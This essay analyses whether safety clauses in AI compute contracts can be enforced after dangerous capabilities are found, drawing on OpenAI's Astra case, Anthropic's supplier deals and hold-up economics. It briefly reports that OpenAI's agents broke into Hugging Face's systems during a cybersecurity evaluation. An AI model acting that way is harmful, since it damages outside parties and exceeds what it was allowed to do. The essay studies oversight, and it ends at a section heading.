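# Can safety conditions in AI compute contracts be enforced when capability findings arrive after signing?

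## Compute contracts and capability findings that arrive after signing

In an AI compute contract, one company (the *developer*) rents computing power from another (the *compute provider*) to train and run AI models. The provider is usually a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) reports that these two developers hold nearly all the signed contracts on its ledger, measured by face value. Many of these contracts last five years or more. In that time a developer can release several generations of models, and it learns what each can do mainly by testing it during or after training. The developer and provider therefore agree on price, quantity and exit rights before either knows what the models will be able to do.

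A compute contract could contain a *safety condition*, a term that limits, suspends or ends the use of the compute when someone finds a danger specified in the contract. The trigger would be a *capability finding*, which is evidence, usually from testing, that a model can do something that bears on safety, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. Such a condition could fail in two obvious ways. The developer, which runs the tests, could keep the result to itself, or the two companies that signed the contract could agree to drop the condition.

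Developers already have safety policies, but they can change those policies on their own. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models whose capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but rolled back that commitment in February 2026. A developer needs the compute provider's agreement to change a contract term. How much protection this adds depends on whether the provider has any reason to refuse.

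### What a compute contract sells, and why developers sign early

"Capacity" can mean several things in a cloud contract. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts*, a law firm's guide for customers, distinguishes on-demand services, instances reserved in advance, discounts in return for committed spending, and blocks of capacity bought before they are needed. The hardware may be dedicated to one customer or shared. A provider may promise only "commercially reasonable efforts" to deliver, and may keep the right to move resources between customers when supply is short. The customer often accepts a minimum spend and a penalty for using too little. The guide covers availability, price and regulatory compliance, and advises customers to examine closely their rights to scale down, exit or renegotiate. It does not discuss customers that have to stop because of capabilities later found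 in their own models.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, public since October 2026, explains in unusual detail why a developer commits to compute so far ahead. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes its statement that the company depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and buys in an "intensely competitive" market, against some of the world's richest technology companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeds that capacity, it has to buy short-term compute, which typically costs more per unit.

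Committing to compute early is risky. If the chips arrive late, the developer loses sales, as Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out. If the chips arrive on time but the customers do not, it pays for idle machines. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its compute regardless. This matters for safety conditions because a developer that holds back a model after an alarming test loses the revenue from that model and, unless the contract provides otherwise, still has to pay for the compute.

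Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and competitors, and the prospectus warns that they could learn things about its business that would inform their own strategies. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to withhold test results from a provider, apart from any wish to hide a danger.

### The basic terms, in a bakery lease

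A baker rents the ground floor of a block of flats for ten years. She builds ovens into the walls, and the landlord lays a larger gas main for her. Both have made a *relationship-specific investment*, spending that is worth much less if the parties separate. The lease has a safety condition that if the ovens put more than a stated level of carbon monoxide into the building, she must stop baking until she repairs them. The *trigger* is the fact someone must establish before the condition takes effect, which here is the level of carbon monoxide.

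Two years in, the baker's own meter shows a leak. The leak is now *hidden information*, something one party knows and the other cannot see. If the landlord drops by while the alarm is sounding, the leak becomes *observable*, meaning both parties can see it. Even then, it is *verifiable* only if one of them can prove it to a court or an arbitrator, for example with a dated reading from a calibrated instrument.

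The landlord may now demand a higher rent and threaten to enforce the condition if the baker refuses, knowing that she cannot take the ovens with her. This is *hold-up*, which means using the other party's sunk investment to extract better terms after signing. The baker could do the same if no other tenant would want the gas main. *Renegotiation* is the wider term for any change to the contract after signing that is agreed by those with power to amend it. It can be harmless, as when the two agree on a date for the repair. A *waiver* is an agreement not to apply a condition whose trigger has been met, often in exchange for something.

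Suppose closing for repairs would cost the baker $20,000, and the landlord expects the leak to cause him $4,000 of trouble if baking goes on. If she pays him any amount between those two sums for a waiver, both are better off than if the lease were enforced. The families upstairs face an expected harm of $100,000, but they are *outsiders*, people who may suffer the harm but are not parties to the contract, so their harm is left out of the bargain. A contract is *renegotiation-proof* if those able to amend it will never jointly prefer to replace it, whatever they learn. This lease is not renegotiation-proof, because the baker and landlord will both prefer to replace it once they know the meter reading.

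If the baker owes rent even while the ovens are cold, her lease resembles a *take-or-pay* compute contract, under which the developer must pay for a minimum amount of compute even if it uses less. If either side may end the lease on three months' notice without giving a reason, the lease allows *termination for convenience*.

The comparison has limits. A gas meter is cheap and measures a quantity everyone can agree on, but no such instrument exists for an AI model's capabilities. Unlike a gas leak, which is simply a defect, a model's dangerous ability is often one that customers are paying for. For example, the ability to find software flaws helps both defenders and attackers.

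### From signing to performance: the case of GPT-6 Astra

The relevant events follow a fairly fixed order. The parties sign the contract and then invest. The developer tests a model and makes a finding, which it discloses or conceals. The parties may then renegotiate. During performance, which comes last, the supply of compute, the payments and the use of the model either continue or stop. Most of these events have known dates in the case of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

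OpenAI signed and announced a new agreement with Microsoft on 28 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Alongside terms on ownership and intellectual property, OpenAI contracted to buy an "incremental" $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft confirmed the figure to investors the next day. The public summary contains no condition tying the purchase to a capability finding, and AIStockWire found in November 2026 that most of OpenAI's contract value had no disclosed cancellation terms. Astra is therefore an example only of a capability finding that arrived after signing, since nothing in the public summary indicates that the events of August 2026 had any effect under the Azure contract.

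What did apply was a policy of OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical one needs them during development too, whatever the plans for release. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two descriptions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
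- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The finding came a little over nine months after the signing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It had run the tests over the previous few days and reached the conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI disclosed the finding quickly and, as far as outsiders can tell, without being forced to. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

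Acting on the finding was expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment, with the largest planned run still on hold. Astra was only part of the reason. In July, in an incident that did not involve Astra, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from the new security standards, and estimated that monitoring alone used compute equal to about 20% of the inference compute (compute spent running models) being monitored. It did not give a dollar figure or identify the compute provider for the paused runs, so the cost to any particular contract is unknown.

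On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the Critical threshold, the first the company had placed at that level, and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August. Two days after the Critical designation, it launched Astra to a limited set of organisations and announced that wider access would follow through its own service, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) followed on 8 September. OpenAI's posts from these weeks mention no talks with a compute provider about the finding. Performance of the compute contracts continued, and two of the largest compute providers were now selling the model.

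### Three tests of enforceability

A compute contract could include a clause that suspends training compute once a model is Critical, though the Azure contract is not known to have one. Whether anyone could enforce such a clause depends on three separate things.

One question is whether the trigger can be established. In Astra's case, 25 days passed between "cannot rule out" and "meets". A clause triggered by reasonable suspicion would have taken effect on 7 August, but one triggered by the formal designation would have taken effect four days after the big training run restarted. An arbitrator would also have to decide how many systems count as "many" and which count as "hardened".

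OpenAI's evidence was substantial. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI then built a second benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while working through it. In expert-led assessments, the model escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and, separately, went from ordinary user access to full control of a hardened operating system. But OpenAI built the second benchmark, ran it and reported the results itself. It also obtained the benchmark results using the access it gives for defensive security work. In its ordinary form, Astra refused 91.5% of the prohibited cyber requests in one of OpenAI's tests. A developer disputing the trigger could argue that the model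 it sells does not have the capability.

Even if the parties agree that a safety condition has been triggered, it remains open whether a court or some other mechanism would apply the remedy. A judge might award damages where the clause calls for switching off the machines, and paying the compute provider would not protect people at risk from the model. An expert panel could decide faster, or the contract could let the provider cut off supply on its own. The Preparedness Framework keeps the decision inside the developer. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. That arrangement led to a costly pause in August 2026, but it also left OpenAI to decide when the pause should end.

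The parties might also waive the condition before it reached a court, since their incentives to enforce it look weak. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft took $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, the quarter of the Astra finding. That was almost 11% of Microsoft's sales, though the company did not separate cloud fees from its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft also owned about 24% of OpenAI. A provider in that position would lose money as both supplier and shareholder if it stopped its customer's work. A provider with competing models might want its customer to stop, but it might equally use the threat of a stoppage to get a better price.

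A waiver can be reasonable. If OpenAI was right that its safeguards had caught up by September, a clause that nobody could waive would have kept machines idle needlessly. But the people best placed to judge whether a waiver is safe also profit from it.

Outsiders bear much of the harm if that judgement is wrong, but they take no part in the negotiation and may not even know there is anything to negotiate. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself did not learn of the break-in until a week later. Hugging Face was not a party to the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement and would have had no vote on any change to it.

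## What published compute contracts say about safety, exit and payment

At least one compute provider has publicly claimed the right to cut off a developer on safety grounds. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent compute from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had bought his AI developer xAI in February. Musk wrote on X that he had met senior people at Anthropic to learn how they kept their models good for humanity, and was impressed. Shortly afterwards he claimed a right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) reproduced the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* and remarked that Musk would presumably decide for himself what counts as harm.

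The trigger in that post is a harmful action by an AI, and a capability finding shows only what an AI could do. If Anthropic's tests showed that a new model could break into hardened systems, but the model had not attacked anyone, SpaceX would struggle to argue that the harm had occurred. The wording is also vague, so SpaceX could use it as a bargaining threat, and a court might find it hard to apply.

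### The SpaceX agreements from May to November 2026

Neither company is known to have confirmed that the condition appears in the signed agreements. SpaceX described the agreements in the prospectus for its stock market listing, two weeks after the announcement. In the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either party may end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The passage contains nothing about harm. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the same exit right.

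Later that month Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and his reason was commercial. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he had told Anthropic that SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very scarce.

SpaceX chose not to publish the agreements. A company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. In a reply to the Commission on 1 June, SpaceX said it did not depend on these agreements because it could easily find other users for the machines and either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" (quoted in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026).

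The deal had grown by October. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that the two companies had signed and amended several agreements since May, and that it would spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. It expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December 2026, after which it will pay about $3.1 billion a month. Neither side may cancel during initial periods that end in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, either may cancel on 90 days' written notice. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* points out that the $120.5 billion is a maximum, which SpaceX cannot count on receiving.

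The exact days in January and March are not public, so estimates of the earliest possible exit differ. Cape Fear Advisors estimates early April for the first agreement and the end of May for the second. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) gives the end of April and the end of June.

Infobae knew of no cancellation notice as of 17 November. Six days earlier, a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts had circulated on X with the claim that the contract would not run past mid-2027, but neither company confirmed it. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. According to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, he told a New York Times conference the day after Infobae's report that Anthropic was highly likely to keep renting and wanted much more capacity.

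### What a safety condition adds to a right to leave

Once the lock-in periods end, SpaceX can take its machines back by giving notice, and it doesn't need a reason. It could do so after an alarming test result, or because it wants the chips for its own models. It therefore won't need a safety condition, and a clause that required it to show harm to humanity would be harder to use than simply giving notice.

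A safety condition could matter a great deal during the lock-in. If Anthropic found a dangerous ability in a new model in December 2026, SpaceX would have to keep supplying compute until at least April under the first agreement and at least the end of May under the second, unless it had a safety condition or some other ground for stopping. Even after the lock-in, exit would take 90 days, which is slow. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. A safety condition that took effect at once would let SpaceX stop sooner than its exit right allows.

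A suspension is also easier to reverse than an exit. If SpaceX ended the agreements, Anthropic would have good reason to continue the same work elsewhere. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* describes software Anthropic has built to spread its workloads across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Losing SpaceX would still hurt Anthropic. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic does not name the supplier of that short-term compute, but SpaceX received almost the same sum that quarter from a single customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic.

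That customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue for the quarter, so SpaceX would lose a lot by using either right. The loss might be brief if SpaceX could still easily find other users for the machines, as it told the regulator in June. But replacing one AI developer with another would not obviously make anyone safer.

### Commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel

SpaceX is unusual among Anthropic's large suppliers. The Google and Microsoft figures in the table below are from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which cites a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September. The Amazon terms are from Mint, which cites the public version.

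| Provider | Anthropic's commitment | Runs to | Payment and exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic pays the minimum whatever it uses |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic pays the minimum whatever it uses, and may cancel only for Amazon's material breach |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | May 2033 | Anthropic may cancel only for Microsoft's uncured material breach |
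| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side may leave on 90 days' notice after the lock-in |

A material breach is a failure serious enough to let the other party end the contract, and it is uncured if the party at fault does not fix it in the time allowed. The exception for uncured material breach does not help a developer with an alarming test result, because Microsoft has not broken any promise if Anthropic's model, Claude, turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic also has about $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom. Neither side may cancel these leases unless the other defaults.

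Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on later events. Cape Fear Advisors reports that the commitments had reached about $895.4 billion by Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November. Of that, about $213.8 billion was under arrangements that a party could terminate or that would begin only if a condition was met. Anthropic's examples of such conditions are the other party's ability to secure financing, facilities or regulatory approvals. Anthropic's $34.9 billion commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility.

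These companies are evidently willing to let tens of billions of dollars depend on events after signing. The conditions they have described concern money, buildings and permits. An arbitrator could check most of these from documents, for example whether Lambda has signed a lease, but would find it much harder to decide whether a model is too dangerous to run.

### Paying for compute that a developer idles for safety

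Suppose a developer with a take-or-pay contract has promised to spend at least $10 billion a year and expects to use $12 billion of compute. Halfway through the year it finds a dangerous capability, and a safety pause cuts its use for the year to $7 billion. It still pays $10 billion, which is $2 billion less than it expected but includes $3 billion for compute it never used. If it had planned to use only the minimum, the pause would have saved it nothing.

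The cost of a pause under a minimum-spend contract depends on how often the provider compares use with the minimum. If it does so only at the end of a ten-year contract, the developer can make up for a pause by using more compute later. If it does so every year, the developer pays for that year's shortfall and cannot recover the money later. Anthropic has told investors that it must pay Google the difference if its spending falls short, and that similar terms apply to Amazon, but the published accounts do not give the interval between comparisons. The cost is easier to calculate for the SpaceX agreements because they set a monthly price. At $3.1 billion a month, leaving all that capacity idle for two weeks, the length of the training pause OpenAI described in August, would waste roughly $1.4 billion.

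A developer can reduce this waste by giving the machines other work. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool, has more customer demand than it can serve, and spent at least two-thirds of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 on training, research and internal use. If it stopped training one model, it could use the freed machines to run older models for paying customers. The cost of a safety condition therefore depends heavily on its wording. A clause that halts work on one model may waste little compute, but if a clause lets the provider take back the machines, the developer can't use them to serve customers.

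Delaying a new model would still put pressure on a developer's finances. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals, by stated amount, will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, a rate of about $68 billion a year. Kahn quotes Anthropic telling investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

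A contract could ease this pressure by cancelling the fees for compute that a safety condition suspends. CoreWeave, which rents out AI servers, has agreed to similar terms with OpenAI for other kinds of stoppage.

### When CoreWeave may switch off a customer

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which the two companies signed in May 2025, is public apart from some redactions. It gives CoreWeave very little freedom to stop the service. Apart from a suspension that OpenAI itself requests, CoreWeave may suspend access only in these cases:

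- A law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it.
- A regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand.
- The two companies have agreed on a planned outage.
- An unforeseeable event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a war or a power failure, prevents it from supplying the service.
- OpenAI has failed to pay undisputed fees within a set time after notice.

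For the first four causes for suspension, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI as soon as it learns of one, unless the law forbids notice, and must use its best efforts to restore the service. If the cause is a court order or something similar, CoreWeave must also help OpenAI challenge it if OpenAI asks. A government could therefore stop OpenAI's work on these servers by making a binding demand of CoreWeave, but CoreWeave could not stop it because it considered a model dangerous.

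OpenAI does not pay for service it loses to one of these suspensions, unless its own breach of contract was the sole cause of the order or demand. The published text gives it no such relief if it finds a danger itself and chooses to stop. OpenAI therefore has a financial incentive to wait for a regulator to force CoreWeave to suspend the servers.

The contract includes an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service. Many contracts let the provider suspend or terminate service when a customer breaches such a policy. Under this contract, if OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or violates the policy, CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, meaning that OpenAI covers CoreWeave's costs from third-party claims. CoreWeave "shall not have the right to terminate" for such use. Another clause lists the documents whose violation counts as a material breach, and the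 list does not include the acceptable-use policy. So even if the policy gained a rule about dangerous capabilities, CoreWeave could not use it to switch off the servers.

The indemnity could still be expensive for OpenAI, because the contract's general limit on damages doesn't apply to it. But OpenAI would have to pay only if someone sued CoreWeave, presumably after the harm was done.

CoreWeave also has no right to search OpenAI's data for problems. Even with a valid ground for termination, such as a material breach that OpenAI failed to fix, CoreWeave would have to keep the service running for a transition period. The minimum length of that period is redacted, and only OpenAI may shorten the period.

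CoreWeave kept more freedom in its *Master Services Agreement* with another customer, Meta. It may temporarily limit or suspend the service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, to protect the security of its own network or its suppliers' systems, or to comply with a government demand. It must notify Meta only when it acts on a government demand, as soon as possible and if the law allows. If Meta violates the acceptable-use policy, it breaches the contract, and no adjacent clause limits CoreWeave to an indemnity.

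Suppose AI agents running on CoreWeave's servers broke into an outside company, the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave would have to keep the servers running until a court or regulator told it to stop. Under its contract with Meta, CoreWeave could cut the agents off immediately, but only if they also threatened its own network or its suppliers' systems. Neither contract gives CoreWeave a published right to act on a test result showing a model could carry out such an attack.

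These two contracts also give reason not to rely on the standard acceptable-use policies that Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish for cloud customers. OpenAI negotiated away CoreWeave's power to terminate for violations of its acceptable-use policy, and a customer that spends $110 billion may well have done the same elsewhere. Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus cover what it must pay the three companies and when it may cancel, but not when a provider may suspend the service.

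### Providers that are also shareholders and lenders

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, Mint reports, and may invest another $20 billion. Its stake cannot exceed 12%, its shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or board observer. Amazon therefore cannot use its shares to make Anthropic stop or continue work on a model. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had an option to buy up to $10 billion of stock when Anthropic went public. The chipmaker AMD committed to buying up to $5 billion, according to CNA.

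The loans may matter more than the shares. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in instalments of $5 billion, each depending on Anthropic reaching a set amount of computing capacity. A developer that slowed its expansion for safety reasons might have to wait longer for that money.

Broadcom's terms could make a fall in revenue more expensive for Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, a summary of Fortune's reporting, Anthropic may cover lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the increase would cost almost $1.7 billion a year. The summary doesn't give the revenue conditions, so it is unclear how long a model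 would have to stay off the market before Anthropic missed them.

Customers also invest in providers. Alongside a contract worth up to $11.9 billion, CoreWeave issued $350 million of its stock to OpenAI, which gave OpenAI a financial interest in CoreWeave's success. Nvidia, another CoreWeave shareholder, has agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that this agreement runs through 2032. A similar guarantee could compensate a provider for servers idled by a safety condition, although Bloomberg does not mention safety as a purpose of Nvidia's agreement.

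### What the redactions leave open

The CoreWeave–OpenAI agreement may contain a safety condition that the public text does not show. The redactions cover the time OpenAI has to fix a breach, the limits on damages, the exact scope of its indemnity, and a passage in the termination clause. The order forms, which set the quantities and prices, are also confidential. They take priority over the main agreement if the two conflict, so the parties could have put a safety condition in an order form.

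There is some reason to doubt that the omitted text includes a right to switch off OpenAI's servers because of a test result. CoreWeave states at the top of the filing that it left out only information that it considers immaterial and treats as confidential, and such a right would be hard to call immaterial. But CoreWeave made that judgement itself, and the agreement also required OpenAI's consent to file the terms.

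The SpaceX agreements are even harder to assess, because SpaceX did not file even a redacted copy. The passages that Willison and Cape Fear Advisors quote from the two companies' filings cover price, capacity, duration and notice. Musk's claimed right to reclaim the compute could be in the full text or in a separate letter, or it may appear only in a post on X.

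## Hold-up and waiver when both parties know the finding

Suppose a compute contract contains a safety condition with a precise trigger, and the developer and the provider both see the test result the day it arrives. Suppose also that either could prove the result in court. (A later section deals with developers that hide their findings.) Even then, both companies may profit from waiving the condition when the model is dangerous, and one of them may invoke it to get a better price when the model is safe. Economists analyzed both problems in the 1970s and 1980s, using examples such as printing presses and car bodies.

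### How a sunk investment creates leverage

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagined a publisher that hires a printing press for $5,500 a day. The press costs its owner $4,000 a day to buy and install, spread over its life, and $1,500 a day to run, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. The first publisher can demand a discount of almost $2,000 a day, and the owner is better off accepting than losing the customer, even though the owner would not have bought the press at that price.

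The press owner can also have leverage over the newspaper, which is in trouble if it cannot print tomorrow's edition. The owner might demand more than $5,500 and blame breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs. Klein and colleagues note that such excuses are hard to disprove in court. A vague safety condition would give a compute provider a similar excuse, that the model was dangerous.

Even a clear contract gives only partial protection. The press owner can credibly threaten to remove the press, even though removing it is illegal and a court might forbid it, because the newspaper would suffer losses while it waited for a ruling. A developer halfway through a training run is in much the same position.

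*Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) summarises how the idea developed. Oliver Williamson argued in books of 1975 and 1985 that hold-up is common wherever trading partners make relationship-specific investments. The partners cannot write a contract that names the best action for every possible future, and they have to invest before they know which one will occur. Once they know, they bargain, and the investor loses part of the return to a partner that bore none of the cost. The investor expects this, so it invests too little. Oliver Hart and John Moore gave this argument its best-known mathematical form in 1988.

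Two years earlier, Hart and Sanford Grossman had used hold-up to help explain why firms buy each other. In their theory, the owner of an asset has the right to decide anything about its use that the contract leaves open. So if a compute contract does not mention dangerous findings, the provider still controls its machines and the developer still controls its model.

Klein and colleagues also expect common ownership to be the remedy when a lot of money is at stake. Their main example is General Motors, which agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. The exclusive deal protected Fisher's investment in specialised machines. But demand then soared, and General Motors thought it was paying too much. Fisher also refused to build plants next to those of General Motors, which bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Other economists have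 since disputed this history.

Common ownership has mixed effects on AI safety. No provider can hold up a developer that owns its data centres, but that developer can also drop a safety rule without anyone else's consent.

### A waiver that pays both companies

This example uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars. A training run is worth 100 to the developer, which has agreed to pay a fee of 40 for the compute. Supplying the compute costs the provider 25. If the run stops, the provider can rent the machines to someone else and earn 10 after costs. Tests then show that the model is dangerous, and outsiders will lose 150 if the run goes ahead. The safety condition suspends the run and cancels the fee, which leaves the developer with 0.

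| | Developer | Provider | Both companies | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Run continues at the old fee of 40 | 60 | 15 | 75 | −150 | −75 |
| Waiver at a new fee of 67.5 | 32.5 | 42.5 | 75 | −150 | −75 |

The two companies have 10 between them if they obey the condition and 75 if they waive it, so a waiver gains them 65. If they split that gain equally, each ends up 32.5 better off than under suspension. The provider must then make 42.5 after its costs of 25, so the fee rises from 40 to 67.5.

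Both companies would sign this waiver willingly, and the harm would still occur. The condition would move 27.5 from the developer to the provider without protecting anyone else.

A take-or-pay clause weakens the developer's bargaining position. If the developer owes the 40 even while the run is suspended, it starts the negotiation from a loss of 40, and the provider starts from a profit of 50. The joint gain is still 65, but an equal split now puts the fee at 107.5. The developer would pay more than the run is worth because refusing would lose it even more money.

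The companies might hesitate if they had to bear some of the harm themselves, for example because a court made them compensate the victims. If they bear half of it, the waiver costs them 75 and gains them 65, so they let the suspension stand. The condition holds only if the parties together bear more than 65/150, or about 43%, of the harm. It makes no difference which of them pays, provided that company can afford to, because they can adjust the fee to compensate. But if the two could raise at most 60 before going bankrupt, they would profit from the waiver however strict the law was.

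The 43% figure also holds only if harm is certain, and a capability finding usually shows only that harm is possible. If the chance of harm is one in two, the expected harm falls to 75, and the parties would refuse a waiver only if they bore at least about 87% of it. If the chance of harm is below 43%, the expected harm is less than 65, and a waiver is better even when outsiders' losses are counted in full.

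### Coase's bargain needs the outsiders at the table

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the people affected will agree on whatever arrangement creates the most value, no matter who held the rights at the start. The example fits his argument as far as the two companies are concerned. The run continues either way, at 40 without a safety condition and at 67.5 with one, so the condition changes only who gets the money.

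If the outsiders could join the negotiation, the run would no longer go ahead. They would pay up to 150 to stop it, and the companies would accept anything over 65, so a payment of 107.5 would leave both sides better off. If the outsiders had a right of veto, they could stop the run without paying. The companies could offer at most 65 for their consent, which the outsiders would refuse.

In practice, the outsiders take no part in the negotiation. The future victims of a cyberattack do not know that they will be victims, and even if they did, each would be tempted to let the others pay. The companies therefore agree on the deal that is best for the two of them, even though it also affects the outsiders.

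This omission runs through the theory of hold-up, where economists who call a contract "efficient" usually mean efficient for those who signed it. Edlin and Reichelstein state in a footnote that their "socially optimal" quantity maximises the sum of the buyer's and seller's payoffs. They add that it may not maximise the total for all three if a third party acts strategically, for instance by setting a monopoly price. People harmed by an AI model differ from that third party because they take no action, but their payoffs are also left out of the sum.

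### A false alarm as a bargaining tool

Suppose the model is safe, but the contract contains a vague condition like the one Musk described for SpaceX's deal with Anthropic. The provider invokes the condition anyway and offers to resume supplying compute for a higher fee.

Before the run, the developer has to spend 50 on preparations that have no value elsewhere, such as adapting its software to the provider's chips. If all goes well, the developer earns 60 from the run and comes out 10 ahead. If the provider invokes the condition and the two parties split the gain from resuming equally, the fee rises to 67.5. The developer then earns only 32.5 from the run and loses 17.5 overall.

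A false alarm therefore costs the developer 27.5, against a hoped-for profit of 10. The developer will invest only if it expects a false alarm less than 10/27.5 of the time, or about 36%. Otherwise, a safe and profitable run never takes place.

Genuine findings affect investment too. If nobody could waive the condition, a developer whose model proved dangerous would recover none of the 50 it invested. At a fee of 40, it would invest only if it thought the chance of such a finding was below about 17%. The possibility of a waiver makes the developer more willing to invest, which helps to explain why both companies might prefer a condition they can waive. They could also agree at the start on a lower fee to compensate the developer for the risk.

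The provider can be the victim instead. Suppose it spends 12 on a hall designed around the developer's machines, and nobody else wants to rent them. It expects to earn 15 from the run, for a profit of 3. But a rival provider has spare capacity at the same fee of 40, and the contract cancels the developer's fees whenever the developer reports a dangerous finding. The developer reports such a finding without believing it and threatens to move the run to the rival.

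If the deal ends, the developer still earns 60 elsewhere and the provider earns nothing. Continuing it would earn them 15 more in total, and an equal split gives the provider 7.5. The fee therefore falls from 40 to 32.5, leaving the provider with a loss of 4.5. The provider will build the hall only if it thinks the chance of such a false report is below 40%. Cancelling the fees makes an honest safety pause cheaper, but it also gives the developer more reason to claim one dishonestly.

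Reputation restrains both companies to some extent. Klein and colleagues argue that businesses often keep their promises because breaking them would lose them future trade, and that a customer can strengthen this incentive by paying a little more than the minimum. A provider known for false alarms would struggle to sign the next developer. The incentive weakens when a relationship is about to end, because there is less future trade to lose.

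But reputation is unlikely to prevent waivers. Developers would have no commercial reason to avoid a provider known for granting waivers, and some might prefer such a provider.

### What option contracts and damages repair

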